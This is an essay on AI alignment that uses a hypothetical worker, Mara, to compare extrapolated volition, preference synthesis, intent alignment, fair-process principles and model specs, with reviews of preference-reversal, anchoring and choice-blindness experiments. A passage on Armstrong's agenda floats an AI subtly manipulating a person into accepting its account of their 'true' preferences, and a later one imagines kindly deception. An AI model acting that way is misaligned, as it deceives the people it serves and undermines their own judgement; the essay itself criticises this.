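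People specify whose deliberation to model, how to model that person, and the hypothetical world in which the deliberation happens. The AI has to estimate what the person would conclude. The hypothetical person resolves any conflicts, so a hypothetical Mara would have to choose between an absorbing job and free evenings by whatever method she thought best.

As one participant points out in *formalizing value extrapolation*, an online discussion of the proposal, the AI only has to reason about the likely result of the deliberation, not run it. People can already be confident that the deliberators would not endorse torture, and an AI that reasons as well as people do could be confident of it too. Similarly, an AI can tell that Mara would not choose lower pay for work she hates without simulating centuries of deliberation.

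Critics in the same discussion doubted that the hypothetical person would do what was asked. One said it was like being kidnapped and shut in a box for life with an obvious moral question, and that the prisoner might be tempted to answer wrongly out of spite. Christiano answered that someone with unlimited computing power would probably begin by making the place extremely pleasant. The critic thought this was dangerous too, because a person who can create any companion or pleasure might never get round to the question. Christiano granted that the situation could change people's values in other ways. For example, someone who realised they existed only in a hypothetical world might change their mind about how much hypothetical people matter.

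Christiano describes the proposal as the first precise goal he knew of that would not obviously have terrible results if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but he does not consider it an adequate way to control an AI. In *Indirect decision theory*, he says he is not yet convinced that people must work out decision theory (the study of how to choose rationally) themselves instead of leaving it to an AI.

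### Combining a person's partial preferences

Stuart Armstrong stays closer to the person as they are now. He had helped to prove that behaviour alone cannot reveal anyone's goals, so he looked for goals in how people think. In his research agenda, as described in the Future of Life Institute interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), people supply the assumptions, the definitions and the method for combining preferences, and the AI does most of the inferring.

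Armstrong starts from *partial preferences*. A partial preference is a comparison someone makes in their head between two situations that differ in one respect, as when Mara imagines getting home at six instead of eight. Some partial preferences are about the world and some are about what kind of person to be. Others, called *meta-preferences*, are about preferences themselves, such as a wish to care less about status. The AI would extend all of these to situations the person has never considered and combine them into a *utility function*, which scores every outcome according to that person's preferences.

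A fixed starting method settles conflicts between preferences, and meta-preferences can then modify it in specified ways. In a much simplified example, Mara is choosing between two jobs and gives interest a weight of 3, free time 3 and status 4. A management job rates 5, 3 and 9 on these, and a job training new staff rates 7, 5 and 4. Management wins by 60 to 52. If her wish to care less about status halves its weight, training wins by 44 to 42. The designers have to decide in advance how much such a wish can change the weights. It isn't obvious that it should change them at all, since her liking for status and her dislike of that liking are both her own preferences.

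The method also corrects for mistaken beliefs. If Mara wants to be a manager only because she thinks it would make her happy and respected, the AI treats happiness and respect as what she wants, and steers her away from management if the job would not bring them.

Extending a partial preference can be very hard. One reader of the agenda valued the existence of happy conscious minds but did not know how to tell which physical systems contain one. Armstrong agreed that the machine learning of the time could not do this. He wanted an adequate result rather than an elegant one, and argued that even a crude approximation would avoid obvious disasters. He reasoned that if ordinary people can see that nobody wants total loneliness as a cure for painful relationships, a very intelligent AI can see it too. He put the chance of reaching safe AI by this route at 10% or a little more.

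Combining several people's preferences adds another problem. In *combining individual preference utility functions*, Armstrong considers weighting each person's utility function by intensity and adding the results. But many people have preferences about how others live. If Mara's sister badly wants her to stay at the insurer, simple addition counts the sister's wish against every other job Mara might take.

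Armstrong also expected people to reject a machine's account of their "true" preferences just because a machine had produced it. He suggested that if the account were known to be safe, the AI might subtly manipulate the person into accepting it. A reader replied that people who discovered this would trust the AI less and might rebel more. The exchange shows how easily an estimate of what someone would want can begin to take priority over the person's own objections.

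### From an undefined goal to a prediction

All three proposals replace a question nobody knows how to approach with one that evidence can help answer. Yudkowsky says the key is to set up the problem so that approximating the answer becomes "a question of simple fact". For example, there is no agreed method for finding out what Mara should want, but a system could try to predict what she would choose after a month in each of six jobs and then a quiet month to decide. This is very hard, but it is the same kind of task as predicting whether she would enjoy a film, and a system that is better at prediction will do it better.

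In Hadamard's terms, a procedure that always ends in exactly one choice guarantees that an answer exists and is unique, but not that it is stable. A small change to the procedure may still change the choice.

The approach also leaves room to correct mistakes, whereas a list of principles preserves whatever its writers got wrong. Yudkowsky was thinking of slavery, which many people once regarded as normal. He wanted an AI that could anticipate which present customs later generations will find equally appalling.

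A question can be well defined and still be useless to an AI. In the discussion of Christiano's proposal, one critic imagined replacing the brain recordings in the definition with a cryptographic hash of them, a short code that no practical computer can turn back into the original. In principle the definition would still pick out the same person, since an unlimited search could find the recordings that match the code. But from the definition alone, the AI could not even work out that this person would object to torture. Christiano hoped an AI would realise it could learn about the deliberation by watching people or asking them. That is reasonable, but it brings back the earlier difficulties, because to predict what Mara would want on reflection, the system needs a good model of her as she is now, including which of her habits are mistakes.

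### Two routes to two careers

Reflection can change what people care about, so the order in which they learn things may affect where they end up. Suppose Mara starts by giving interest and free time a weight of 5 each, and has to choose between the same two jobs as before, the fascinating one (9 for interest, 3 for free time) and the duller one (4 and 9). After trying a job, she shifts 2 points of weight towards whichever of the two contributed more to her enjoyment of it. Two procedures each give her a month in both jobs and then ask her to choose:

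| Job she tries first | Weights after the first job (interest, free time) | Weights after both jobs | Final scores | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fascinating | 7 and 3 | 9 and 1 | Fascinating 84, duller 45 | Fascinating |
| Duller | 3 and 7 | 5 and 5 | Fascinating 60, duller 65 | Duller |

Both procedures give Mara the same experiences and facts, and neither involves deceiving her. After the first, she would say she had learned how much she needs absorbing work, but after the second, she would say that no job is worth giving up her evenings for. She could approve of whichever procedure she went through, so her approval can't show which one was right.

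Defenders can reply that reasonable routes may converge more often than this toy example suggests. Learning that an employer is about to go bankrupt would put Mara off the job, whatever else she had learned first. Even routes that diverge may have much in common. If a system simulated 100 reasonable routes and 55 ended in the fascinating job, 45 in the duller one and none in management, it could drop management from the search and tell her about the split. Idealisation looks much more reliable for ruling jobs out than for picking one, so it makes sense that Yudkowsky is more cautious about steering than about preventing.

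He also accepted that different starting procedures might lead to different final ones, each best by its own standard, and did not mind as long as people ended up somewhere good to live. That answer helps less in Mara's case, because if her goal is unformed, the difference between the two jobs is what she asked about.

### Who chooses the procedure

Since the procedure can determine which career Mara chooses, choosing a procedure is partly a choice about what matters. One procedure might have her decide in a calm hour at home, on the theory that stress distorts judgement. Another might have her decide at the end of a shift spent in flooded kitchens, on the theory that people forget how a job feels. The designer has to decide whether to treat her distress as a bias or as evidence, and could not settle that by gathering more facts.

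Mara could choose the procedure herself, but she may be as undecided about how to choose as about what to choose. If her present choice is final, she can no longer discover that she picked a bad procedure. If a wiser Mara is to choose instead, someone must first define what makes her wiser. Yudkowsky recognized this circularity and proposed starting with improvements that can be described without defining wisdom, such as knowing more and thinking faster. The improved person would then define wisdom for the next round. This gives the process a starting point, although "knowing more" already involves unstated choices about which facts come first and how vividly she experiences them.

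Philosophers have not settled what makes a desire open to criticism when someone wants a thing for its own sake. Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, rejects the answer he gave in his own book thirty years earlier and looks for a better one in what it is to be an agent. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) rejects the idea that humanity has a hidden goal that AI must help it discover, and denies that people build their complex ethics on a shared core. If that is right, different cultures might not converge however long they reflected.

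Some people may not want to reflect on their values. In *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart*, an online discussion, a questioner suggests that people's moral views depend heavily on their surroundings and on competition for status, which may lead many of them to want their views frozen. An AI would then have to either stop before it had corrected much or impose reflection on people who had refused it.

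One can reply that every way of helping Mara involves a value judgement, including doing exactly what she says on a Friday afternoon. I think that is right, but accepting it means giving up any claim that idealisation is neutral. A system that uses a procedure for idealising her preferences should at least tell her which one it used and what another would have recommended.

### What reflection might remove

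Mara will not leave her father's town. On reflection, she might accept an *evolutionary debunking argument* that this commitment has no good basis. Natural selection favoured ancestors who cared for close relatives, because relatives share genes, and it would have done so whether or not such care was valuable. According to the argument, the strength of her feeling is therefore no evidence that the care is valuable, and she should discount it. A procedure that drops every want whose origin fails this test could result in her moving 300 miles away for a better job, which would appal the present Mara.

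The argument is too broad because it applies to nearly everything people value. Evolution also helps to explain why people dislike pain and enjoy company, so a procedure that applied the test consistently might leave Mara with nothing to want. If it removed her devotion to her father but kept her dislike of pain, somebody would have decided where to stop applying the test. The argument is also strongest against the view that feelings detect independent facts about value. If what is good for Mara depends on what she would care about after reflection, there may be no independent fact that she gets wrong by loving her father. Yudkowsky similarly says that a physical explanation of why someone values a thing does not devalue it.

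His definition also offers some protection, because it counts only the desires that people would want it to count. Mara would surely want her love for her father counted. But a bigot might want his hatred counted, and a rule that protects whatever people now hold dear would protect that hatred too.

Ordinary learning can also replace one set of concerns with another. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to know whether a huge random pattern in a mathematical game would eventually die out. Enough education might turn the hunter-gatherer into someone like the computer scientist, and it is unclear in what sense the new goals would still be what the hunter-gatherer wanted. Yudkowsky expected changes that would shock people today, as the America of 2000 would have shocked many Americans of 1800,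 including abolitionists. He is right that shock does not prove a change is a mistake, but the later person's satisfaction with it is not proof of improvement either.

### Recent versions

Two papers from 2026 keep part of the idea but give up the single endpoint. *Position* (2026) accepts that AI should aim at something better than people's revealed preferences, but sets accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules as minimum requirements, arguing that almost any goal needs these to succeed. If an AI following Yudkowsky's proposal concluded that idealised people would endorse some kindly deception, it would deceive them. The minimum requirements rule this out, so an AI adviser could not exaggerate Mara's chances even if it predicted that she would later be grateful. Beyond these requirements, the paper leaves room for people's different values. The requirements are roughly the kind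 of advance commitment that Yudkowsky rejected when he declined to write a bill of rights. They are easier to check than a prediction about idealised humanity, but they do little to settle which job Mara should take.

*Positive Alignment* (2026) treats coherent extrapolated volition as a forerunner of its own aim of helping people flourish. But it focuses on many people and organisations pursuing different goals now, rather than on what a single superintelligence should optimise, and it does not assume that flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint.

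Yudkowsky did not want people to consult their extrapolated volitions for advice. He thought they should invent their own philosophies, because otherwise they might one day ask and learn that they had no other method left. The same could happen to Mara. If she decides about work by asking a system what she would decide, the system has no decision of hers to predict.

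## The view that goals should be left to people

Mara could make the decision herself and use an AI system only to inform it and carry it out. Many people would find this answer obvious, but its defenders disagree about why it is right. Some think an assistant with the right motives can be useful without a theory of its user's values. Others want people to agree on rules for how assistants should behave. Großmann doubts that "human values" refers to anything definite enough for a machine to aim at.

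### An assistant that tries to help

In 2018, Christiano proposed a deliberately narrow definition of alignment, under which an AI is aligned with someone if it is trying to do what that person wants. The definition covers the AI's motives but not its knowledge or skill. He compares such an AI to a human assistant who is doing their best. An assistant who mistakenly buys apples for someone who prefers oranges is still aligned, because they were trying to get what the person wanted.

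An AI like this could start helping Mara without a complete account of what she values. Finding out what she means by "happier" would be part of the job. It would decide whether to ask her something by weighing how much the answer matters to her, how confident it already is and how annoying the question would be. It would change course when she objected and stop when she told it to. (Whether a system would remain open to correction once it was confident is a separate question.)

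One researcher explained the appeal of this definition by comparing it with the usual plan of writing down the right goal and then building a system that achieves it. Under that plan, a small error in the goal can lead to terrible results if the system is powerful. A system that is trying to help but isn't yet very good at it is more likely to make small mistakes. There are also human examples of this second approach, since many people sincerely try to help one another, but nobody has managed to define everything another person wants. The researcher admitted that the idea is informal and that few people had worked on it at the time.

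Christiano grants that "what the person wants" is even less clear than "trying", and that nobody can build an AI that tries to do what a person wants without making the phrase clearer. It works well enough for goals Mara has but hasn't stated. If she hasn't yet formed a goal, a system that tries to do what she wants can only help her decide, and only if she wants that help.

A critic objected that Christiano's definition makes this kind of help sound less urgent than it is by treating it as a matter of competence. A system with excellent motives could still give people wrong but extremely persuasive arguments about their values. The critic seems right, because good motives make a system more likely to try to help Mara decide but don't give it the skill to do so well.

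### What a good assistant would do

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes a different standard, the norms of the role a system plays. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should behave as a good assistant would. According to the paper, developers already train models partly in this way. The raters who compare answers usually judge which is more helpful or less harmful, not which they would enjoy most. Their ratings are therefore evidence of what makes an answer good, but only weak evidence of what the raters want for themselves.

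The paper suggests that a good assistant doesn't assume that what someone prefers in one context holds in another. It respects the values behind a request, leaves room for those values to change, and won't harm other people on its user's behalf. The most important norm for Mara is that when a choice is hard, and she may find the options impossible to compare, the assistant should help her make an informed choice without claiming to know which option is best. The paper includes careers among its examples of matters on which people's preferences may be incomplete, and where an AI should not treat some options as best merely because of its programming.

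This changes what the system does with Mara's ratings. The fascinating job rated 9 for interest and 3 for free time, and the duller one rated 4 and 9. A third job that rated 3 and 2 would be worse than either in both respects, so the system could drop it without knowing how she weighs interest against free time. It would not rank the remaining two, but it could tell her what she would give up by taking each, arrange for her to talk to people who do them, and leave the choice to her.

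The paper accepts trade-offs in narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people generally know how to weigh cost against quality or time against comfort. A system can reasonably learn those weights. It could, for example, choose Mara's train to an interview by balancing price against travel time.

These norms can conflict with Christiano's definition. Suppose Mara is tired of deliberating and tells the system to pick a job for her. A system that tries to do what she wants has some reason to pick one, but a system that must stay agnostic about hard choices has some reason not to. Refusing, though, would override her decision to stop deliberating. Perhaps the system should say that it can't tell which job is better and offer to toss a coin. This would respect her request without presenting a guess as knowledge of what is good for her.

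### Standards from a fair process

Someone has to decide what counts as a good assistant, and people disagree about that too. Gabriel argues that the main task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse, rather than the true ones. Gabriel and Keeling develop this into an account of alignment in *A Matter of Principle* (2025). They argue that telling an AI simply to follow people's intentions, or to be helpful, honest and harmless, gives too little guidance when several parties are involved and overlooks the need to justify the AI's behaviour to everyone it affects. They propose that AI should follow principles that result from a fair process.

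One such process uses the *veil of ignorance*, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Rawls. As *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (2023) explains, people choose principles without knowing what position they will have in society, so they can't favour their own. People choosing rules for job-hunting assistants this way wouldn't know whether they would be Mara, a rival applicant or an employer. They would probably forbid assistants from inventing qualifications, since any of them might be the rival who loses the job. They might also require assistants to disclose when an employer has paid to have a job recommended.

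Rules like these would protect Mara, but they wouldn't settle whether she wants absorbing work. A fair process settles competing claims between people, and no one else has a claim to decide this for her. Looking for a fair compromise between the Mara of Sunday night and the Mara of Friday afternoon, as if they were two claimants, has problems. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* points out that it is hard to say how much weight each of a person's past, present and future selves should get, and that treating them as separate claimants ignores what makes them one person. Mara also has to live the week that follows from her choice, and a compromise that gives her half of each job may suit neither version of her.

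People may also fail to agree on any principles. The paper proposes that where a system barely affects others, each person can use one that serves their own goals. In other cases, it suggests using norms that people *would* agree on if they negotiated. That is sensible for filling gaps in an existing agreement, but it requires predicting what people would accept under conditions that don't exist. Idealisation requires the same kind of prediction, and both raise the question of who sets the conditions.

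Current training methods may not qualify as fair processes either. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* describes some of them as steps in the right direction, including *constitutional AI*, which trains a model to follow written principles, and training on people's judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. But in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, Schuster and Kilov (2025) argue that neither these two methods nor crowdsourcing gives an AI adequate justification or political legitimacy for taking sides where reasonable people disagree on moral questions. Their argument applies to how much Mara owes her father but not to how she should format her CV, so it leaves a system plenty of useful work.

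### No stable target

Großmann accepts that principles from a fair process are more plausible than a single correct set of values, but says that this approach moves the problem to defining a fair process. For example, people could disagree about whether employers should help to write the rules for job-hunting assistants, and a vote to settle this would need rules about who votes. But the approach is still progress if defining a fair process is easier than finding the correct values, since people who disagree about religion, for instance, can still agree that nobody should judge their own case.

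Großmann's deeper objection is to treating alignment as a property that developers can build into a model, verify and then rely on. Human values conflict, vary between people and change over time, partly in response to AI, so they do not define one fixed target. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) annotated 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and rely heavily on preferences instead. This shows that researchers use the term loosely, but not that a better definition is impossible.

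Großmann argues that even when the target is definite, no general method can guarantee that a complex system will meet it in every situation. Großmann cites a proof that no algorithm can always determine whether an AI system from a sufficiently expressive class satisfies a given non-trivial alignment property on all possible inputs. Such worst-case results don't rule out success in restricted settings, as Großmann concedes. People also rely on human advisers without such a guarantee.

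Großmann replies that rare failures add up at scale. A careers adviser who goes badly wrong in one conversation in 100,000 would probably retire without ever doing so. A system with the same failure rate and a million conversations a day would go badly wrong about ten times a day.

A system could also serve every user well and still cause harm. Großmann mentions that people could always submit hundreds of job applications, but that the effort used to discourage them. If Mara's assistant sends 200 applications because each takes almost no effort, and every other applicant's assistant does the same, employers will receive more than they can read. Mara may then be worse off than when everyone sent five.

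Großmann therefore recommends treating safety as a continuing process, in which developers and institutions watch for harmful effects and adapt. Narrow tasks are easier to handle because someone can specify the target in advance. A system could list openings within thirty miles that pay at least Mara's current salary, and draft applications without being able to send them. Anyone could check whether it had done so. It would not have "make Mara happier" as a target, because nobody has said what would count as success.

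This is mainly an argument against considering alignment solved, and it only indirectly supports leaving goals to people. Großmann insists that people and institutions remain responsible for what they delegate to AI, and it is hard for them to take responsibility for pursuing an aim they never chose.

### Every instruction leaves gaps

An AI that acts for people can't avoid adding something to what they have said. Suppose Mara asks the system to find ten jobs near home and draft applications for them. This is much clearer than "find me work I'll be happier in", but the system still has to decide how far away counts as "near", whether to include part-time jobs, and what to emphasise from her eleven years of experience.

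Written principles have the same problem. In *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, Razeghi (2026) argues that general principles rarely determine how they apply to a particular case, so an AI that follows them must also interpret them. Razeghi cites findings that the principles conflict or favour neither answer in a substantial share of the data used to train models on people's preferences. *Constitutional AI Alignment* quotes an instruction from the original research on constitutional AI that responses should above all be "wise, peaceful, and ethical". Mara's sister and her oldest colleague could both accept that standard and still disagree about whether a wise adviser would encourage her to leave the insurer.

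Defenders of leaving goals to people can answer that filling small, reversible gaps is different from choosing someone's ends. If the system takes "near" to mean a forty-minute drive and Mara had twenty in mind, she can see this from the list and correct it in seconds. She can't correct it in seconds if the system decides that she values interest above free time and resigns on her behalf. The researcher who supported Christiano's definition thought a well-motivated AI would easily realise it should avoid irreversible, high-impact actions until people understood their values better.

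The critic replied that what counts as high-impact or irreversible depends on what a person values. An AI might undo the effects it knows about and miss the one that matters to the person. For example, Mara can withdraw an application to a rival firm, but she can't undo her manager having heard about it. How bad this is depends on how much she cares about her manager's trust. If a system is very uncertain about someone's values, almost anything it does could cause a serious and permanent loss by some standard it can't rule out.

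This reply is strong when applied to a very powerful AI that can take actions nobody has taken before, but much weaker when applied to an assistant that helps with a job search. Nearly everyone regards resigning, signing a contract or spending their savings as hard to undo, and language models can identify these steps as such. A system could leave them all to Mara and still do most of the work of her job search.

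Small gaps can still add up to a large one. Suppose there are 10,000 openings, and the system applies four reasonable defaults: full-time, permanent, within thirty miles, and open to people with Mara's existing qualifications. If each default removes half the openings that remain, she will see 625. The last default also removes teaching if she would need to retrain for it, so she may never consider it. She could reverse any of these defaults in a moment, but that protects her only if the system tells her it has applied them.

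### What OpenAI tells its models

AI developers around the world have begun to publish documents that describe how their models should behave, but Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) note in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that there is little independent guidance on writing them. OpenAI's document, the Model Spec, shows how a leading developer approaches ambiguous requests.

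The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. To prevent such mistakes, it says the assistant should consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals and "ask clarifying questions as appropriate". *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* also lists a guideline that models should "state assumptions", and Mara would need this to notice the four defaults. OpenAI said in February 2025 that its models should "empower users to make their own best decisions" and avoid "steering users with an agenda".

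OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models should "exercise good judgment" where their instructions don't cover a case, while staying true to what people intend and accepting their oversight. The revision names human agency as one of five core values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The revision also adds a principle that models should cooperate when people monitor, correct or stop them, as the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026). Much of this also describes Christiano's assistant and the good assistant of *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*.

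These rules work best for unstated goals. The user with the cluttered desktop knows which files matter, so the model can find out by asking. For an unformed goal like Mara's, "as appropriate" doesn't specify when a model should stop asking and start offering her jobs to react to. The revision may not help much with such cases. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) considers it similar in philosophy to the earlier version, and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so a model can't learn from them what to do when the choice is difficult.

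It also matters which people the goals are left to. Under the revised rules, as Newsroom America describes them, OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. If Mara uses an assistant on a recruitment site, the site is the developer. It could presumably limit the assistant to its own listings, and Mara would then choose her goal from a range that a company had selected for commercial reasons.

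A published rule is also only a statement of what a developer wants. According to *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the new document and that it is exploring new ways to train them. Razeghi adds that a model's interpretation of its principles shows up in the answers it gives people, so an audit that uses a fixed set of prepared answers can miss failures. To find out whether a model leaves Mara's goals to her, someone would have to examine how it behaves in conversations like hers.

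## Whether people have settled goals to be found

The five views differ in what must be true of Mara before an AI starts to help. Inverse reinforcement learning and clarifying questions can only recover a preference that she already has. If a language model fills gaps with what people typically want, its guess can be right or wrong only if she has preferences of her own. Idealisation starts from her present wants, so its result may vary if they change from day to day. Much less needs to be true of her for an assistant to help her form a goal, or to inform her and leave the decision to her.

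We can't tell from Mara's one conversation whether another way of asking would have led to a different goal. Experimenters can study this effect by asking one person for the same preference in two ways, or by giving groups different starting points and comparing them. Psychologists have done both for more than fifty years.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave people pairs of bets that were worth about the same on average. In one pair, the safer bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier bet offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. In the first experiment, 173 students chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they imagined owning each bet and named the lowest price they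 would sell it for.

Someone who prefers the safer of two bets should ask at least as much for it as for the riskier one. But when students had chosen the safer bet, they later put a higher price on the riskier one 83% of the time. When they had chosen the riskier bet, they put a higher price on the safer one only 6% of the time. The students had rated how strongly they preferred each bet they chose, and these ratings were as high for the choices they later contradicted as for the others.

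Careless mistakes can't explain this. Lichtenstein and Slovic considered a model in which people truly prefer the safer bet with the same probability p in both tasks, but sometimes report the opposite in error. To fit the results, p(1 − p) would have to be greater than 0.25, which is impossible.

Their explanation is that people use different methods for the two tasks. To set a price, they start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually by too little, which favours the riskier bet. When they choose, they have no such starting point and can compare the bets feature by feature. The reversal rate also depended on how the experimenters asked for a price. It fell to 51% when another group named the most they would pay to play each bet, while the rate of the opposite mismatch was 27%.

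In a third experiment, 14 students played the bets for money. They made every choice and set every price three times, and before the last round the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers. Eleven of them still reversed at least once. A transcript published by Lichtenstein and Slovic shows one student reversing all three times. He chose the safer bet each time and always priced it at 400 points, but he priced the riskier bet at 500, 650 and 550.

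Such a person can lose points without playing either bet. A trader sells him the riskier bet for 550 points, swaps it for the safer bet he says he prefers, and buys the safer bet back for 400. The trader then has both bets again and has gained 150 points. The experimenters interviewed the eleven students and pressed them to resolve the conflict. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion and three more after hearing about the trader, while two insisted that their original answers showed how they really felt. Most people evidently want to be consistent once they see the problem, but making two answers agree doesn't show which of them was right.

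The effect also appears outside student samples. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas, including for bets that lose money on average.

Mara might likewise choose a secure job over a risky one with a large bonus, yet demand more money to give up the risky offer than the secure one. If one system asked her to choose and another asked her to name a figure for each offer, they would infer different goals, even though she answered both sincerely.

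### Arbitrary prices in a sensible order

Armstrong and Mindermann cited an experiment in which social security numbers affected what people would pay. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (*Coherent Arbitrariness*, 2003) showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. For each product, the students first said whether they would buy it at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then named the most they would pay. They knew they might have to buy one of the products at these prices.

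Students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered $56 on average for the keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard more than a cordless trackball, and the better wine more than the ordinary one. They apparently had no settled price for a keyboard, but they knew they preferred it to the trackball.

The students may have been unsure how good the products were, so Ariely and colleagues played 132 people an unpleasant noise to make sure they knew exactly what they were pricing. They first asked some people whether they would listen again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. Over nine rounds, the first group demanded 40 cents on average to hear the noise again and the second group 60 cents, and the gap did not close with experience. Both groups asked for more when the noise lasted longer, as would be expected.

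In another version, people with high social security numbers demanded $5.76 on average, while people with low ones demanded $3.55. At the end, everyone ranked the noise among everyday annoyances such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk. The numbers had no detectable effect on the ranking, so here too only the price was arbitrary.

The first figure people considered had the most lasting effect. Forty-four students heard three different noises and considered payments of 10, 50 and 90 cents, either in that order or in reverse. By the third noise, both groups had seen the same three figures, but those who started with 10 cents asked for 45 cents on average, compared with 63 for those who started with 90. Ariely and colleagues suggest that people settle on a somewhat arbitrary first value and then keep their later answers consistent with it.

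That would make consistency a poor test of whether a goal existed before anyone asked about it. If a system first asks Mara whether she would change jobs for an extra $2,000 a year, she may then ask for a little more for a longer commute and more again for weekend work. If it starts at $20,000, her answers may be just as consistent, but with much higher amounts.

Later research suggests that the effect on prices is real but often smaller than in these experiments. Maniadis, Tufano and List tried to replicate one of the studies and considered the attempt a failure (*One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*). Uri, Joe and Leif, who write the blog Data Colada, replied that the new results were entirely consistent with the original ones (*Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, 2013). Yoon, Fong and Dimoka note that such starting figures, or *anchors*, reliably affect numerical estimates, but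 that studies of their effect on preferences have had inconsistent results (*The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, 2019).

The largest review, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, combines 2,601 results on all kinds of judgements. Anchors shifted people's answers by about 0.8 standard deviations on average, a large effect that remained after correcting for unpublished studies that found no effect. But the effect was weaker, and perhaps absent, when the anchor was a random number or when people had money at stake. The keyboard experiment had a random anchor, money at stake, and only about eleven students in each fifth, so the gap between $16 and $56 is probably unusually large.

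### Explaining a choice one did not make

A system could ask Mara for her reasons as well as her choices. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, tested how far people's explanations depend on what they actually chose. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed the participant the chosen photograph and asked them to explain the choice. Three times, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

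Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and at most 26% including those they mentioned later. They did somewhat better with unlimited time to look, but no better when the two faces were very different. The researchers call this failure to notice *choice blindness*. Independent raters found the explanations for swapped photographs as confident, detailed and emotional as those for real choices. Some participants gave reasons that could apply only to the face they had rejected, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde.

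This doesn't show that they had no preference when they chose, because they may have preferred the first face but cared little about the choice and forgotten it within seconds. A few of their explanations fitted only the original face, so some trace of the first choice survived. The stakes were also very low, though later researchers have extended the method to investments and pensions. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* reports that across this research many people miss the switch, even when experimenters take attention and engagement into account.

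The experiment does show that people can sincerely explain a choice with reasons that played no part in it. If Mara says she refused the promotion to protect her evenings, she may be remembering her reason or working out what a sensible person in her position would have thought.

### The same kidney patients several days apart

People don't usually have deep convictions about bets, keyboards or photographs. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) therefore examined moral judgements in *Moral Change or Noise?*. They measured *test-retest consistency*, which is how often people give the same answer when asked the same question again later. They asked members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight respects, including how many years they would gain, how long they had waited, how many children depended on them,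 how much they drank and whether they had committed violent crimes.

Of 1,410 recruits, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions, and 132 of these completed all five. The sessions were about two days apart and contained 60 comparisons each. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients and their features reordered each time so that people wouldn't recognise the repeats. Two of the six were easy, with seven features favouring one patient and one favouring the other. The hardest two had four features favouring each patient.

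The first measure, *response stability*, is the share of times a person gave their more common answer to a repeated case. Someone who chose Patient A in eight of ten presentations has a stability of 0.8. On average, people departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the case, and did so more often in harder cases. If someone departs from their usual answer 20% of the time, or in two of ten presentations, two of their ten answers picked at random have only a 64% chance of matching.

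The second measure, *model stability*, concerns the rule behind the answers. For each session, Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to a person's choices, which gave each feature a weight. They then applied the models from two sessions to 10,000 new pairs of patients and calculated

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If the models agree on 80% of pairs and chance would produce 50%, the stability is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. Sixty answers are few for estimating eight weights, so two models could differ somewhat even if the person's rule stayed the same. But the models agreed slightly less when more time had passed between sessions, which estimation error alone would not explain.

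Instability made people harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues compared the 153 people in the less stable half on both measures with the 147 in the more stable half on both. AI models trained on each person's own answers had an error rate up to 16 percentage points higher for the less stable group. The gap was 5 points with a single model trained on everyone's answers, but that model made more errors for every group. For the least stable people, predictions also tended to get worse as more time passed after the AI had learned from their answers.

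### Noise or a change of mind

An AI should respond differently to these changes depending on why they happened. A participant might start ignoring a patient's past drinking because they thought about fairness and decided it shouldn't count, or because they were tired and stopped reading the line about drinking. Their choices would be the same in both cases, but the AI should adopt the new view in the first case and keep the old one in the second.

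Keswani and colleagues found this ambiguity even among the steadier participants, who tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on, perhaps to save effort or perhaps because they had worked out what they thought mattered. The least stable participants kept using many features and changing how much weight they gave each one. They may not have formed a view yet, in which case an AI should wait, or they may have been answering partly at random.

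The researchers argue that the instability isn't just random, because it was greater for people who used more features and in cases that their models rated as close. This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because noise would also produce more changes in close cases, where someone rates two patients almost equally and a small random fluctuation is enough to change the answer.

They conclude that choices alone, even over several sessions, can't show why a person changed, so researchers also need to collect people's reasons. This is the problem of normative assumptions again, since someone has to decide which changes count as errors. Reasons would help, but choice blindness suggests that people don't always explain their choices accurately.

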